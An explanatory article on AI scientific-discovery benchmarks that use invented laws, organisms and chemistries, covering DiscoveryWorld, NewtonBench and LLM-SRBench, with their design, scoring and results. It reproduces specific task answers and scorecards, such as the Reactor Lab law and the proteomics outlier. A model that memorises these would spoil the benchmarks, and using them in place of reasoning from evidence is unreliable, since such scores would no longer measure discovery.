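# Scientific discovery benchmarks built on invented laws, organisms and chemistries

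## Why benchmark designers invent scientific laws

A scientific discovery benchmark measures how well an AI system can work out a rule from evidence. Some of these benchmarks use rules that their designers invented, such as a force of gravity that weakens with distance at an unfamiliar rate, a reaction rate with an extra term, or a randomly generated network of gene interactions in an organism. Most of the systems tested are large language models, whose training text includes science textbooks, so they can answer many questions about real science without looking at the evidence in the task. Designers invent rules to try to prevent this.

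### Recall and inference

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model given a table of masses, distances and forces can produce this formula in two ways. It can work from the numbers, for example by comparing two rows with the same masses and inferring an exponent of 2 because doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. It can also recognise gravity from the column headings and write down the formula it met in training. A reader can't tell from the formula alone which method the model used. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes these as two channels that can produce the same benchmark score.

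If a benchmark designer changes the exponent in Newton's law of gravitation from 2 to 1.5, doubling the distance divides the force by about 2.8 instead of 4. At ten times the distance, the force falls to about 1/32 of its original value instead of 1/100. The data still form a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the slope is −1.5 instead of −2. A model can find this slope from the data, but if it writes the textbook law from memory, its answer is wrong and the mistake is easy to see.

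The hidden law is the rule that generates a benchmark's observations and that the system must infer. An altered law is a hidden law that designers make by changing a known one, as with the exponent here. Recall means producing an answer from what the model stored in training rather than from the evidence in the task. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorization more narrowly, as the near-exact retrieval of a sequence of words or symbols that the model has seen before. A model that remembers Newton's law and solves it for the distance is relying on recall even if it has never seen the result, because it has not used the data.

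*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of altered physical laws, includes a transcript in which a model falls back on recall. The model had to find an altered law of heat transfer. It tested the textbook formula, in which heat is mass times specific heat times the change in temperature, and ruled it out by calculation. It tried a few variations, which also failed, then ran out of turns and submitted the textbook formula anyway, as the most widely recognised form. That answer would have been marked correct if the task had used the real law.

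Telling the model that the law is unfamiliar doesn't help much. In another of their tests, Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that it was looking for an altered law of gravitation and gave it the variables but no measurements. It guessed that the force falls with the cube of the distance. The hidden law squared the product of the masses and divided by the distance to the power 1.5. Three models took this test across the benchmark, with and without the hint, and none got a single law right. None of them was among the strongest even when the paper came out, and a stronger model might score above zero, particularly if the designers favoured a few obvious changes. But a law can be altered in many ways, and the description doesn't include the change the designers chose.

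The same difficulty comes up outside physics. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026), a study in which a model investigated English usage in a large body of text, calls it the "discovery–recall problem". The model reported that the word "utterly" tends to go with negative expressions, but a model without access to the texts produced much the same claim. The hypotheses came largely from recall, while the counts needed the texts, though the two were not always clearly separate.

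An alternative to invention is to test models on real results that appeared after their training data ended, as Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) do for materials science and genomics in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. But such a test set goes out of date as new models are trained on later data. Researchers also rarely know the mechanism of a real system well enough to say what would have happened under a different experiment, as Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) point out in *LUCA*, a benchmark of synthetic organisms. Researchers can compute the answer in a world they built themselves.

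The distinction also matters for judging hazardous capability. Evaluators can test whether a model knows dangerous published information by asking it questions with known answers, but this tells them little about whether it could work out a dangerous method that nobody has published. Testing that ability requires tasks whose answers are not in the training text. The precautions may differ too. Developers can try to filter hazardous documents out of the training data, but filtering may not remove a general ability to learn from experiments.

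### The five parts of a benchmark

A benchmark of this kind needs a rule generator, an interface through which the system observes or experiments, an answer format, a scorer, and a check that the system isn't answering from memory.

The generator produces the hidden law and computes the observations the system receives. The generator and the interface together form an invented world, a simulated setting whose rules or entities the designers created for the test. In some benchmarks experts write the laws by hand, and in others a program draws them at random. Anyone can reproduce a randomly drawn world from its seed, a number that fixes one random variant of a task. In LUCA, the seed, the difficulty tier and the number of genes determine the whole organism, so another laboratory can rebuild it without a stored file. If old tasks leak into training data, the designers can generate new tasks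 from new seeds.

The system under test gets its evidence through the interface. Older benchmarks provide a fixed table of data, and the task is symbolic regression, the search for a mathematical formula that explains a set of data points. Newer benchmarks test an agent, a language model that works over many steps, choosing experiments, running code and submitting an answer. Designers usually set a query budget, which is the number of experiments the agent may run before it must answer. Without a limit, an agent could try everything, and the test would be a poor measure of whether it knows which experiments are worth running. Gogleva and colleagues allow 31 experiments on an organism with 20 genes, enough to disturb every gene once and use the remaining 11 to follow up unexpected results.

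The agent may submit a formula, a short program, a set of predictions or a written explanation, and the choice affects what the scorer can check. The scorer can compare a formula's mathematical form with that of the hidden law. If the agent submits predictions, the scorer can only count how many were correct, so it may miss a wrong formula that predicts well over a narrow range.

Altering a physical law prevents a model from succeeding by recall alone, but the model can still guess the altered law correctly. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether an agent's account of the altered laws is correct and, separately, whether its record of exploration supports that account. The second grade helps catch correct guesses. GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, gave a correct account in 19.0% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude-Opus-5 did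 so in 16.7%. Accounts that were both correct and supported by the record made up 16.7% of cases for GPT-6-Astra and none for Claude-Opus-5.

The check against recall measures what a model could have achieved without the evidence. The most common version is the data-blind baseline, in which the model must name the law from the problem description alone. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-6 could write 76.0% of a collection of textbook physics formulas this way. Another version changes the facts behind a task but keeps the wording. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which simulates real laboratories from public records, includes such a test. A model that remembered the source study would repeat its conclusion, whereas a model that relied on its own experiments would reach a conclusion that matched the new state of the laboratory. The conclusion matched the new state in 8 of the 10 altered cases that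 allowed a verdict.

### Four degrees of invention

The mildest step is to rearrange a known law. Newton's law of gravitation, solved for distance, becomes r = √(G·m₁·m₂/F), which is equally true but much less familiar. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) includes 111 tasks built this way, after discarding rearrangements that a language model could already solve without data. GPT-4o-mini still identified 7.2% of the remaining laws when tested without data. Zheng and colleagues later ran the test on newer models, and GPT-4.1 identified 35.1%. A model that has memorized the original law and can do the algebra doesn't need the data, so rearrangement offers less protection as models improve.

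Altering the law goes further, because the right answer can no longer be derived algebraically from the textbook version. Designers can change an exponent, as in the gravity example, or an operator, such as replacing addition with multiplication. They usually have to adjust the units of a constant as well. In Newton's law, the units of G cancel the square of the distance. If the distance is raised to the power 1.5 instead, the units of G must change for the formula to give a force.

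A third method adds invented terms to a known law. In a familiar chemical rate law, a substance A disappears at a rate proportional to its concentration, written −kA. Shojaee and colleagues combine familiar terms like this with synthetic ones, such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴), which rises with concentration at first and then falls. The agent can recall the familiar terms but has to infer the synthetic ones from the data.

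Huang and colleagues used additions of this kind to test how much recall helps a model. They first checked which published formulas from current research each of fourteen models could write without seeing any data. They then hid extended versions of the formulas in simulators and let the models experiment. The models recovered at least the published part in 92% of attempts when all of them could already write it, and in 61% when none could. They recovered the complete law, including the new terms, in 12 to 13% of attempts in both cases. Only eleven formulas could be written by every model beforehand, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with the idea that recall supplies the old part of a law and helps little with the new part. For the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a material absorbs light, all fourteen models recovered the published form, but none found the full hidden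 law.

The designers who go furthest make up the entities themselves. The genes in LUCA have labels such as G001, and the organism's visible traits have names such as "displacement-score", so there is no real organism for a model to remember. The names may matter less than one would expect. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), a companion paper, compared organisms that had invented gene names with organisms that had the names of real human genes, over 320 sessions, and found no effect. One plausible reason is that a program generates the connections between the genes, so knowing what a real gene does would not help. Designers can also invent more than a single law. The 120 tasks of *DISCOVERYWORLD* (2024) take an agent through whole cycles of hypothesis, experiment, analysis and action in a virtual environment.

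### The three-way trade-off

Zheng and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks of law discovery had to give up either scientific relevance (tasks derived from real laws), scalability (the ability to produce many tasks), or resistance to memorization. The table gives their own ratings of the benchmarks they list, with the number of problems in each.

| Source of the laws | Problems per benchmark | Scientifically relevant | Scalable | Resists memorization |
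|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known real laws | 120 and 9 | Yes | No | No |
| Complex, little-known laws | 4 and 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Known laws, rearranged | 111 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Synthetic equations | 128 and 5,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Known laws, altered | 324 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A law too obscure for models to have learned makes an excellent test, but such laws are rare and finding each one takes an expert. A program can write thousands of equations overnight, but equations unrelated to nature may test curve fitting more than scientific skill. Benchmark designers try to avoid both problems by altering real laws while keeping their variables and general form.

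The team that made these ratings has its own benchmark in the last row, and some of the ratings are open to dispute. The team marks the 128 synthetic problems as lacking relevance, but Shojaee and colleagues built these extended equations around known scientific terms and had two subject experts check that they were plausible. Scalability is also a matter of degree, since the 324 altered tasks use 108 altered laws that three experts curated from 12 originals, with each law appearing in three experimental settings.

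An altered law also doesn't remove the help that a model gets from its training. An agent that knows real gravity will expect the masses to multiply and the force to fall with some power of the distance, and can start its search there. A human physicist would do the same, so this is not obviously a fault, but it does leave part of discovery untested. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of simulated worlds with non-standard laws, objects that interactive physics tests typically shift the parameters of standard laws and tell the agent which variables matter. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) extends this objection to the form of the model. Before scientists fit any numbers, they have to decide which quantities exist, which of them are hidden and how they interact. Physicists call such a trial form an ansatz. A benchmark that supplies a list of variables, a library of possible terms or a law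 to modify has already made much of that decision for the agent.

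## DiscoveryWorld: a text-based planet for complete research cycles

In DiscoveryWorld, an agent starts in a simulated research colony on the fictional Planet X with a problem such as an unexplained illness or a reactor that won't start. In most tasks, it gets no list of variables or formula to modify. It has to find the instruments, decide what to measure, form a hypothesis, test it and act on the conclusion. Peter Jansen and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, Microsoft Research and the University of Arizona released the environment in 2024 and described it in *DISCOVERYWORLD*.

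Jansen had earlier led the development of ScienceWorld (2022), a text environment in which agents carry out elementary-school experiments. An agent might have to find the boiling point of an unknown substance using a thermometer and a stove. The world has ten connected locations, around 200 types of object and 30 types of task. According to Ai2's *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (2026), models that earned an A on a multiple-choice science exam in 2022 scored below 10% in ScienceWorld, which covers the same material. By early 2025 the leading models scored in the low 80s. But an agent that remembers textbook experiments like these knows roughly what to do. The designers of DiscoveryWorld wanted tasks in which the agent has to come up with the approach itself.

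### How the simulator works

Each world is a grid of 32 by 32 tiles. A tile can hold a table, the table can hold a jar, and the jar can hold a chemical. Every object consists of materials with properties, and the program tracks more than 60 properties in all. Some are bookkeeping, such as whether a door is open. Others are things a scientist would measure, such as density, temperature, radiation, acidity or the nutrients in a patch of soil. The agent usually needs an instrument to detect these.

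Each turn, the simulation sends the agent an observation, and the agent chooses one action. The observation, in a labelled text format called JSON, lists the objects nearby, what the agent is carrying, what it can reach, where it is standing and which way it can move. It also repeats the task description and shows whether the task is complete. By default, it lists only objects within three tiles. Agents that can process images may also receive a screenshot covering 24 by 16 tiles.

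DiscoveryWorld has 14 main actions, including moving, taking, dropping, opening, reading, talking and eating. The most important for experiments is "use", which can apply one object to another, such as a spectrometer to soil. Language models navigated poorly, so Jansen and colleagues gave agents two extra actions that human players don't get. An agent can teleport to a named place, such as the science lab, or to any object it has already seen.

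### Eight themes and ten unit tests

The tasks belong to eight themes. The middle column of the table describes what the agent has to find, and the last column indicates what ordinary knowledge helps.

| Theme | What the agent must find | Knowledge that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Proteomics | Which animal species has unusual protein levels and so migrated from elsewhere | How to spot an outlier |
| Chemistry | A mixture of chemicals that removes rust | How to vary proportions systematically |
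| Archaeology | Which radioisotope tracks age, and which artifact is oldest | Radioactive decay, and the order of the Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages |
| Reactor Lab | How a crystal's resonance frequency depends on a physical property | How to fit a line or curve |
| Plant Nutrients | Which combinations of soil nutrients let seeds grow | Logical rules such as AND and OR |
| Space Sick | Why colonists fall ill after eating local food | Mould, and the effect of cooking |
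| Rocket Science | The speed and fuel needed to reach an orbit | How to measure a planet's size and gravity |
| Translation | What words in an unknown language mean | How to match words to objects and actions |

Each of the eight themes has an easy, a normal and a challenge version, which makes 24 templates. A seed sets the details of a template, such as which species is the outlier, what its protein levels are and where the animals start. The official benchmark uses five seeds for each template, for a total of 120 tasks.

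At higher difficulty, the agent usually has to do more of the reasoning. In the normal version of Archaeology, an instrument displays the age of each artifact. In the challenge version, the instrument measures four radioisotopes, and the agent doesn't know which of them, if any, can date objects on Planet X. It can test them on three artifacts of known type: a stone hammer, a bronze chisel and a pair of iron tongs. Only one isotope's level rises steadily from the oldest of these to the youngest. The agent then uses that isotope to find the oldest of three unknown artifacts and plants a red flag beside it.

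Chemistry gives the agent more feedback along the way. The program computes the cosine similarity between the quantities in the correct recipe and those in the agent's mixture, which reaches 1 when the proportions match. If the recipe is one part of chemical A to two parts of B, pure A scores about 0.45 and equal parts of A and B score about 0.95. The agent can observe this score only through a rusty object, which becomes less rusty as the similarity rises, so it can improve the mixture step by step without trying every combination.

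An agent can fail any of these tasks for reasons unrelated to science, such as being unable to get through a door to reach the laboratory. Jansen and colleagues therefore added ten unit-test themes, small tasks that each test one everyday skill. These include putting an object in a container, measuring an object with an instrument, holding a conversation, unlocking doors, finding a particular room and catching up with a colonist who is walking around. If an agent passes the unit tests but fails the main tasks, a lack of these everyday skills is a less likely explanation.

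### Working through the Reactor Lab

In the Reactor Lab, the agent has to place "quantum crystals" in slots and tune each slot to its crystal's resonance frequency. The reactor activates only when all the crystals are in place and correctly tuned. The normal version has four crystals, and the agent knows the frequencies of two and has to work out the other two. Frequency depends on one of five properties: density, temperature, radioactivity, size or spectrum. The laboratory next door has an instrument to measure each property.

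For one seed, the hidden law is

frequency = 96 × density reading + 102.

Suppose the two known crystals have density readings of 2 and 5 and frequencies of 294 and 582. The frequency rises by 288 while the density rises by 3, so the slope is 288/3 = 96. The constant is 294 − 96 × 2 = 102. If an unknown crystal has a density reading of 3.5, its frequency should be 96 × 3.5 + 102 = 438.

A straight line passes through any two points, so the two known crystals can't show which formula is right. If the same two crystals have temperatures of 10 and 16 degrees, then frequency = 48 × temperature − 186 fits them just as well, and it predicts a frequency of 774 for an unknown crystal at 20 degrees. Unless the other instruments give useless readings, the agent has to test its rival formulas on the reactor. The challenge version has the same problem with three known crystals and a quadratic law, ax²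 + bx + c, because such a curve can pass through any three points with different x values. The easy version avoids the problem by providing only the correct instrument and a law with a slope and no constant.

The program scores the attempt in three ways. It records whether the agent completed the task, gives points for relevant steps along the way, and supplies questions about what the agent learned. The scorecard for the seed above looks like this:

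| Part of the score | What earns credit | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The agent completed the task | Yes or no |
| Process | The agent picked up each crystal | 4 |
| Process | It used each instrument on at least one crystal | 5 |
| Process | It examined each crystal with the critical instrument | 4 |
| Process | It changed the frequencies of the unknown reactors | 2 |
| Process | It set those frequencies correctly | 2 |
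| Process | It activated the reactors | 4 |
| Knowledge | It stated that frequency depends on the density reading | 1 |
| Knowledge | It stated the linear relationship, with the values 96 and 102 | 1 |

The listed process points add up to 21, although the printed total is 25. Thirteen of the 21 are for handling and measuring the crystals, which an agent can do without understanding the readings, so a middling process score is weak evidence of discovery.

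An LLM judge, GPT-4o, grades agents on the knowledge questions. It reads the agent's recorded thoughts or notes and answers each question with a 1 or a 0. In one Translation task, it gave no credit because the agent had heard the word "florpt" around flowers but had never written down that it meant "flower".

### Plants that follow logical rules

The agent in Plant Nutrients works at a botanical research centre. A pilot field contains 12 seeds, some of which have sprouted. The agent can measure five nutrients in the soil and has three test fields whose nutrient levels it can set by computer. To complete the task, it has to grow at least two new plants.

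In the normal version, the plants need one nutrient at a low, medium or high level. The agent can find the level shared by the plots where seeds sprouted. In the challenge version, growth depends on logical relations between nutrients. Under an XOR rule, for instance, a seed grows if the soil contains nutrient A or nutrient B, but not both. An agent that looks only at healthy plants sees some with A and some with B and may conclude that either is enough. It can discover the mistake only by finding a plot with both nutrients and no plant, or by preparing soil with both in a test field.

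No real plant is known to follow the particular rule that a random seed generates, so an agent can't get the rule from knowledge of botany. But it can finish the task without knowing the rule, by measuring the soil under one healthy plant, setting a test field to the same levels and planting two seeds there.

### Agents and scientists in 2024

Jansen and colleagues tested three agents built on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, with no prior exposure to DiscoveryWorld. ReAct writes a thought before each action and continues from its recent history. Plan+Execute plans one step at a time and hands each step to a ReAct agent. Hypothesizer keeps a written memory of measurements and hypotheses, marks each hypothesis as confirmed, rejected or pending, and updates the memory after every action.

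The researchers also recruited 11 scientists with a master's degree or doctorate in a natural science and gave them up to an hour per task. The scientists played only the normal and challenge versions, because someone who had solved the easy version would remember the answer when trying the next one. The table shows the average share of tasks completed and of knowledge credit earned. The scientists' figures for each level are calculated from their results on individual tasks.

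| | Completed: easy | Completed: normal | Completed: challenge | Knowledge: easy | Knowledge: normal | Knowledge: challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38% | 18% | 18% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Plan+Execute | 18% | 18% | 15% | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Hypothesizer | 28% | 23% | 8% | 34% | 19% | 8% |
| Scientists | – | 76% | 56% | – | 65% | 44% |

Across both levels, the scientists completed 66% of the tasks and earned 55% of the knowledge credit. Only about one in nine completed the challenge versions of Space Sick and Rocket Science.

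The comparison is rough. The scientists all played the same seed of each task, while the agents played five. Not every scientist attempted every task, and they could learn from one task to the next. Humans graded the scientists' notes and could award half marks, whereas GPT-4o graded the agents. The agents had to stop after 1,000 steps on normal and challenge tasks, or earlier if a run's cost reached $125. The scientists averaged 3,458 steps on the hardest version of Space Sick, but most of those steps were walking, and agents could teleport.

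These differences don't explain the whole gap. No agent completed a Reactor Lab task at any difficulty, even the easy version, which only required finding a slope. On the normal version, the agents still earned 44% to 51% of the process credit. They picked up crystals and used instruments but didn't turn the readings into a working reactor.

Limited memory may have been part of the trouble. Measuring four crystals with five instruments produces 20 readings, and the ReAct agent had access to at most about its last 40 steps. In a long task, it would have lost an early reading before it needed to fit a line, unless it had repeated the number since.

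Clumsiness also mattered more than the average unit-test scores suggest. ReAct completed 60% of the unit tests and Hypothesizer 64%, which Jansen and colleagues took as a sign that agents had many of the component skills. All three agents always succeeded at conversations and at handing an object to someone, but none succeeded more than 20% of the time at moving through doors, using keys and finding a room.

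A surviving set of notes from Hypothesizer shows both problems in one successful run. The task was to find the odd one out among five animal species. At step 31 the agent used its protein meter on a patch of grass it had mistaken for a pink animal. The notes have a gap between steps 38 and 149. The agent then measured a "vortisquid", whose levels of two proteins were 0.38 and 0.46, while the other four species all had levels between 0.67 and 0.87. It recognised the outlier once it had measured the remaining animals, but getting around was harder, and it had trouble finding the red flag it needed to mark its answer.

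### Finishing a task without explaining it

Some of the scientists who got stuck in the Reactor Lab tried one frequency after another until the reactor started. A scientist who finds 438 this way has the same working reactor as one who calculated it, but doesn't know that density matters and would have to start over with a new crystal. On the normal version, 60% of the scientists completed the task, but their average knowledge score was 36%.

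The gap is wider in Plant Nutrients, where ReAct grew the plants in 60% of normal tasks and 40% of challenge tasks but earned no knowledge credit on either. It could have done this by copying the soil under a healthy plant, though it may also have worked out part of the rule and failed to write it down.

Lucky guesses can have the same effect. In Archaeology the agent chooses among three unknown artifacts, so a random choice is right a third of the time. On the challenge version, 36% of the scientists picked the right artifact, but their knowledge score was 9%, so most of those successes could have been luck. The completion rate is not very informative here without the knowledge score.

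On the challenge version of Rocket Science, the scientists' knowledge score was 33%, but only 11% of them completed the task. Some had evidently learned what they needed to know about the planet but still failed to launch the rocket correctly.

Later designers have tried to remove tasks that reward shortcuts. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) describes a suite of discovery environments in which every difficulty level must pass a test with scripted players. A player that reasons correctly from the evidence must succeed at least 75% of the time, and the best plausible player that skips the reasoning may succeed at most 25% of the time. A random choice among three artifacts would exceed the second limit. To Lorup's knowledge, neither ScienceWorld nor DiscoveryWorld screened its levels this way.

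### New answers and familiar science

DiscoveryWorld's setting is fictional, but its science is meant to be realistic. The conference abstract of *DISCOVERYWORLD* calls the setting "fictional", and Ai2 describes the fictional contexts as a way to stop agents falling back on prior knowledge. But the full paper describes the world as "realistic (but simplified) rather than counterfactual", and explains that agents should be able to apply background knowledge sensibly.

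Both descriptions are partly right. The answers are new because the seed chooses them, so a model can't have memorized that the slope is 96 or that the vortisquid is the outlier. But the science needed to reach the answers is mostly old. In Rocket Science, the agent has to find the radius of Planet X, and it can use the method Eratosthenes used for the Earth over two thousand years ago, comparing the angle of the sun at two places a known distance apart. If the angles differ by 9 degrees, a fortieth of a circle, the planet's circumference is 40 times that distance. A book in the game supplies the formulas for the launch.

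Recalled knowledge is useful in DiscoveryWorld, which is almost the reverse of its role in NewtonBench, where relying on textbook laws leads to a wrong answer. In the Archaeology theme, for example, an agent that didn't know that older objects contain less of a decaying isotope would have no reason to choose one artifact over another.

Jansen and colleagues had a good reason for this choice. They point out that in many game worlds, sensible scientific decisions don't always lead to success. A test of the whole research process should probably also let agents draw on what they know. But a high score could then come either from skill at designing experiments or from having read about enough similar experiments to know which one to copy.

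The Reactor Lab and Plant Nutrients rely least on known science because the relationships to be discovered are made up. Knowing how to fit a line or test a logical rule still helps, but no textbook explains how a quantum crystal's frequency depends on its density. *EvoBelief* (2026), a study of agents that build and test their own models of how an environment works, uses these two themes because agents can't get the laws from prior knowledge or memory of past events.

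### Results since 2024

In 2024, running all 120 tasks cost an estimated $3,360 with ReAct and $8,400 with Hypothesizer, while the researchers paid the 11 scientists less than $4,000 in total. Several of the newer results cover only part of the benchmark.

In April 2026, Ai2 wrote that some of the best systems complete only about 20% of the normal and challenge tasks. The figure is close to the 2024 result, but it may not describe 2026 models. In the same article, Jansen refers to what the best systems could do "a year ago" and asks how likely they are to have become much better.

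*EvoBelief* ran a more specific test with GPT-5.4, a much newer model than GPT-4o, on twelve new instances each of Reactor Lab and Plant Nutrients at each difficulty level tested. None of the comparison agents, including Hypothesizer, completed a Reactor Lab task or earned any knowledge credit there. With the same model, the EvoBelief agent completed most of the normal Reactor Lab tasks and more than half of the challenge ones. In every success, it compared rival equations, then wrote down a prediction for a crystal it hadn't yet tried, and tuned the target reactor only after the prediction had proved correct.

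The two-point problem requires this procedure. The result suggests that GPT-5.4 could do the mathematics and that the other agents failed at organising the investigation. It also means that a DiscoveryWorld score measures a model together with its harness, the software that manages the model's memory, tools and checks.

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, found another large effect of this kind. A ReAct agent succeeded on 43.8% of their DiscoveryWorld test tasks. With a harness revised over rounds of separate training tasks, success rose to 93.8%, and the average number of steps fell from 62 to 23. During those rounds, one agent proposed hidden rules of the environment and another ran experiments to check them. The percentages are all multiples of one sixteenth, so the test set was probably small.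 The improved agent also had an advantage over the agents of 2024, because its harness had already adapted to DiscoveryWorld. The result is good evidence that agents can learn how this environment works, but weaker evidence that they could make discoveries in an unfamiliar one.

Newer environments test other parts of the research process. Lorup's suite includes campaigns in which an agent must commit to eight or more successive answers about one hidden system, with later stages depending on earlier ones. In a pilot run, GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 8 of 14 of these campaigns, while the scripted player that reasons from the evidence solved 13. On the harder tasks as a whole, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 32 of 84 at its default reasoning effort and 57 with maximum effort and a much larger token limit.

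*EmbodiedLab* (2026) tests embodied agents that have to act to find things out. Of seven frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest success rate, at 41.4% over 35 tasks, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 35.7%. Both scored above 60 out of 100 for process, which credits the milestones an agent reaches before it fails. As in the Reactor Lab, agents often got well into an investigation without finishing it.

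A simulated laboratory also leaves out much of what makes evidence hard to interpret. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended discovery, objects that ScienceWorld and DiscoveryWorld abstract away real datasets and standards of evidence. In the proteomics data, for example, the designers placed the outlier about four times as far from the centre of the cluster as the other animals, so anyone who plots the numbers can see it. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation is a low-fidelity version of the physical world and that success in it may not carry over to real discoveries.

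## Rearranged and extended equations for symbolic regression

LLM-SRBench gives the system a table of measurements, a description of the problem and the meaning of each variable, so the system only has to find the formula, whereas a DiscoveryWorld agent has to collect its own measurements. The benchmark consists of LSR-Transform, which has 111 known physical laws in rearranged form, and LSR-Synth, which has 128 laws that combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones.

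### Signs of memorization in the Feynman equations

Shojaee and colleagues started from the Feynman benchmark, a set of 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures that had become a standard test for symbolic regression programs. Most of these programs have no built-in knowledge of physics, so a famous equation tests them as well as an obscure one does. But the famous equations probably appear many times in a language model's training data.

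The team looked for signs of recall by having Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, propose formulas repeatedly and tracking their error. The error should fall gradually if the search is learning from data, but on the Feynman equations it dropped sharply within the first few iterations. The formulas also had the right form much more often than on the new tasks. A model that recognised the problem and wrote down the answer would produce this pattern.

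Easy equations could also produce this result, so the team compared equations of equal complexity, measured as the number of variables, constants and operations in a formula. For example, m × a has a complexity of 3. Averaged across methods and models, the rearranged equations were considerably harder than the originals at the same complexity, even among the shortest formulas.

Some of this gap may come from how the team chose the tasks. They discarded rearranged equations that Llama-3.1-8B could solve without data, but the Feynman set had no such filter. Formulas of the same length can also differ in difficulty, since a product is easier to find from data than the square root of a difference. Running a program with no knowledge of physics on both sets would help separate these explanations from recall.

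### How to rearrange a law

One of the Feynman equations gives the energy of an oscillator:

E = ¼m(ω² + ω₀²)x²

Here m is the mass, x is the displacement, and ω and ω₀ are two angular frequencies. In the original task, the system gets values for these four variables and has to find the formula for E. To make a new task, the designers pick one of the inputs, such as ω, as the new target and make E an input instead. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, then solves the equation for ω:

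4E = m(ω² + ω₀²)x²

ω² + ω₀² = 4E/(mx²)

ω = √(4E/(mx²) − ω₀²)

The measurements stay the same. Suppose one row of the table has m = 2, ω = 3, ω₀ = 1 and x = 2. The energy is ¼ × 2 × (9 + 1) × 4 = 20. In the original task, the system has to predict the energy from the other values. In the new one, it is given the energy and has to predict ω, which the rearranged formula gives as √(80/8 − 1) = 3.

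The designers then remove any rows where the new formula is undefined, for example because it divides by zero. Finally, GPT-4o writes a description of the new problem.

Most of the Feynman equations have several inputs, so the 100 originals produced 471 candidates. SymPy couldn't solve 53 of them. The team removed 307 of the remaining 418 because their formulas were much longer than the originals, and it wanted the difficulty to come from unfamiliar form rather than length. This left 111. The published counts list all 307 removals under complexity, so it isn't clear how many tasks the team removed because Llama-3.1-8B could solve them without data.

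Some rearrangements make more scientific sense than others. An engineer could solve the energy equation for m to find the mass that would store a given amount of energy. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that other versions, including square-root formulas for a frequency like the one above, don't correspond to a natural physical question. Some also obscure cause and effect, as when a formula presents force as the result of acceleration.

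### How to extend a law

For LSR-Synth, the designers asked GPT-4o to list familiar terms for a scientific problem and then to invent new ones. In a chemical reaction, the law gives the rate at which the concentration A changes over time. Adding the familiar term −kA to the synthetic term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), with separate constants, gives

dA/dt = −kA + k′A²/(1 + βA⁴)

When k = 0.1, k′ = 1 and β = 1, the familiar term contributes −0.1 at A = 1 and the synthetic term contributes +0.5, so the concentration rises. At A = 3, they contribute −0.3 and about +0.11, so the concentration falls. A system that submitted −kA from memory would predict a fall at every concentration. One task in the benchmark combines these two terms with a third that represents a decaying reaction rate.

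The team put each combination through three checks. A numerical solver had to find a well-behaved solution, which ruled out equations whose values grew without limit or never changed. GPT-4o then judged whether the equation was new in its scientific context. After the solver had generated the data, two subject experts reviewed the equations and plots for plausibility.

Each task has 5,000 evenly spaced data points. In the chemistry, biology and physics tasks, the points run from time 0 to time 60, and the designers reserve the last 500 for an out-of-distribution test. The materials science tasks relate stress to strain and temperature, and the designers reserve 500 points at one end of the temperature range.

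By a count of the published list, the 36 chemistry laws use only four familiar terms and seven synthetic ones, such as sin(√A) and cos(log(A + 1)). A program that can fit all eleven terms has the building blocks for every chemistry task.

### How the search methods work

Systems for these tasks usually search in a loop, which *Deliberate Evolution* (Pang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides into three stages. The program picks a promising earlier formula, and a language model proposes a variation with the constants left blank. A numerical optimiser then fits the constants, and the program scores the result and adds it to the collection of earlier formulas.

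The first round of results included three such methods. LLM-SR, developed earlier by some of the benchmark's researchers, writes each formula as a short Python function with up to ten adjustable constants. It keeps ten separate collections of formulas so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early. LaSR leaves most of the search to PySR, a conventional program that mutates and recombines formulas. Its language model compares good formulas with bad ones, describes in words what the good ones have in common, and uses these ideas to suggest new formulas. In SGA, a language model proposes the form of a law and a simulation adjusts its constants.

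Pang and colleagues argue that a single error score is too little feedback for the model because it doesn't show what is wrong with the formula. Their method adds diagnostic tools. In one physics task, the hidden law had the form sin(t) + xt + x³, and the current formula was xt + x³. A tool detected that the errors followed sin(t). The model added that term, and the mean squared error fell from 0.44 to less than 10⁻¹¹. Without the tool, the model added x², and the error fell only to 0.12.

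### The 2025 results

Shojaee and colleagues tested each method with Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, allowing 1,000 model calls per task. The table shows the best result for each group of tasks. "Within 10%" is the share of tasks in which the formula's predictions were within 10% of the true value at every test point. The last two columns are for PySR alone, which is given the numbers but not the description.

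| Tasks | Best symbolic accuracy | Method and model | Best within 10% | PySR: symbolic accuracy | PySR: within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSR-Transform | 31.5% | LLM-SR, GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 8.1% | 56.8% |
| Chemistry | 11.1% | LLM-SR, GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 0% | 41.7% |
| Biology | 25.3% | LLM-SR, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Physics | 9.9% | LLM-SR and LaSR, GPT-4o-mini | 36.4% | 4.5% | 29.6% |
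| Materials science | 28.1% | LaSR, GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 0% | 68.0% |

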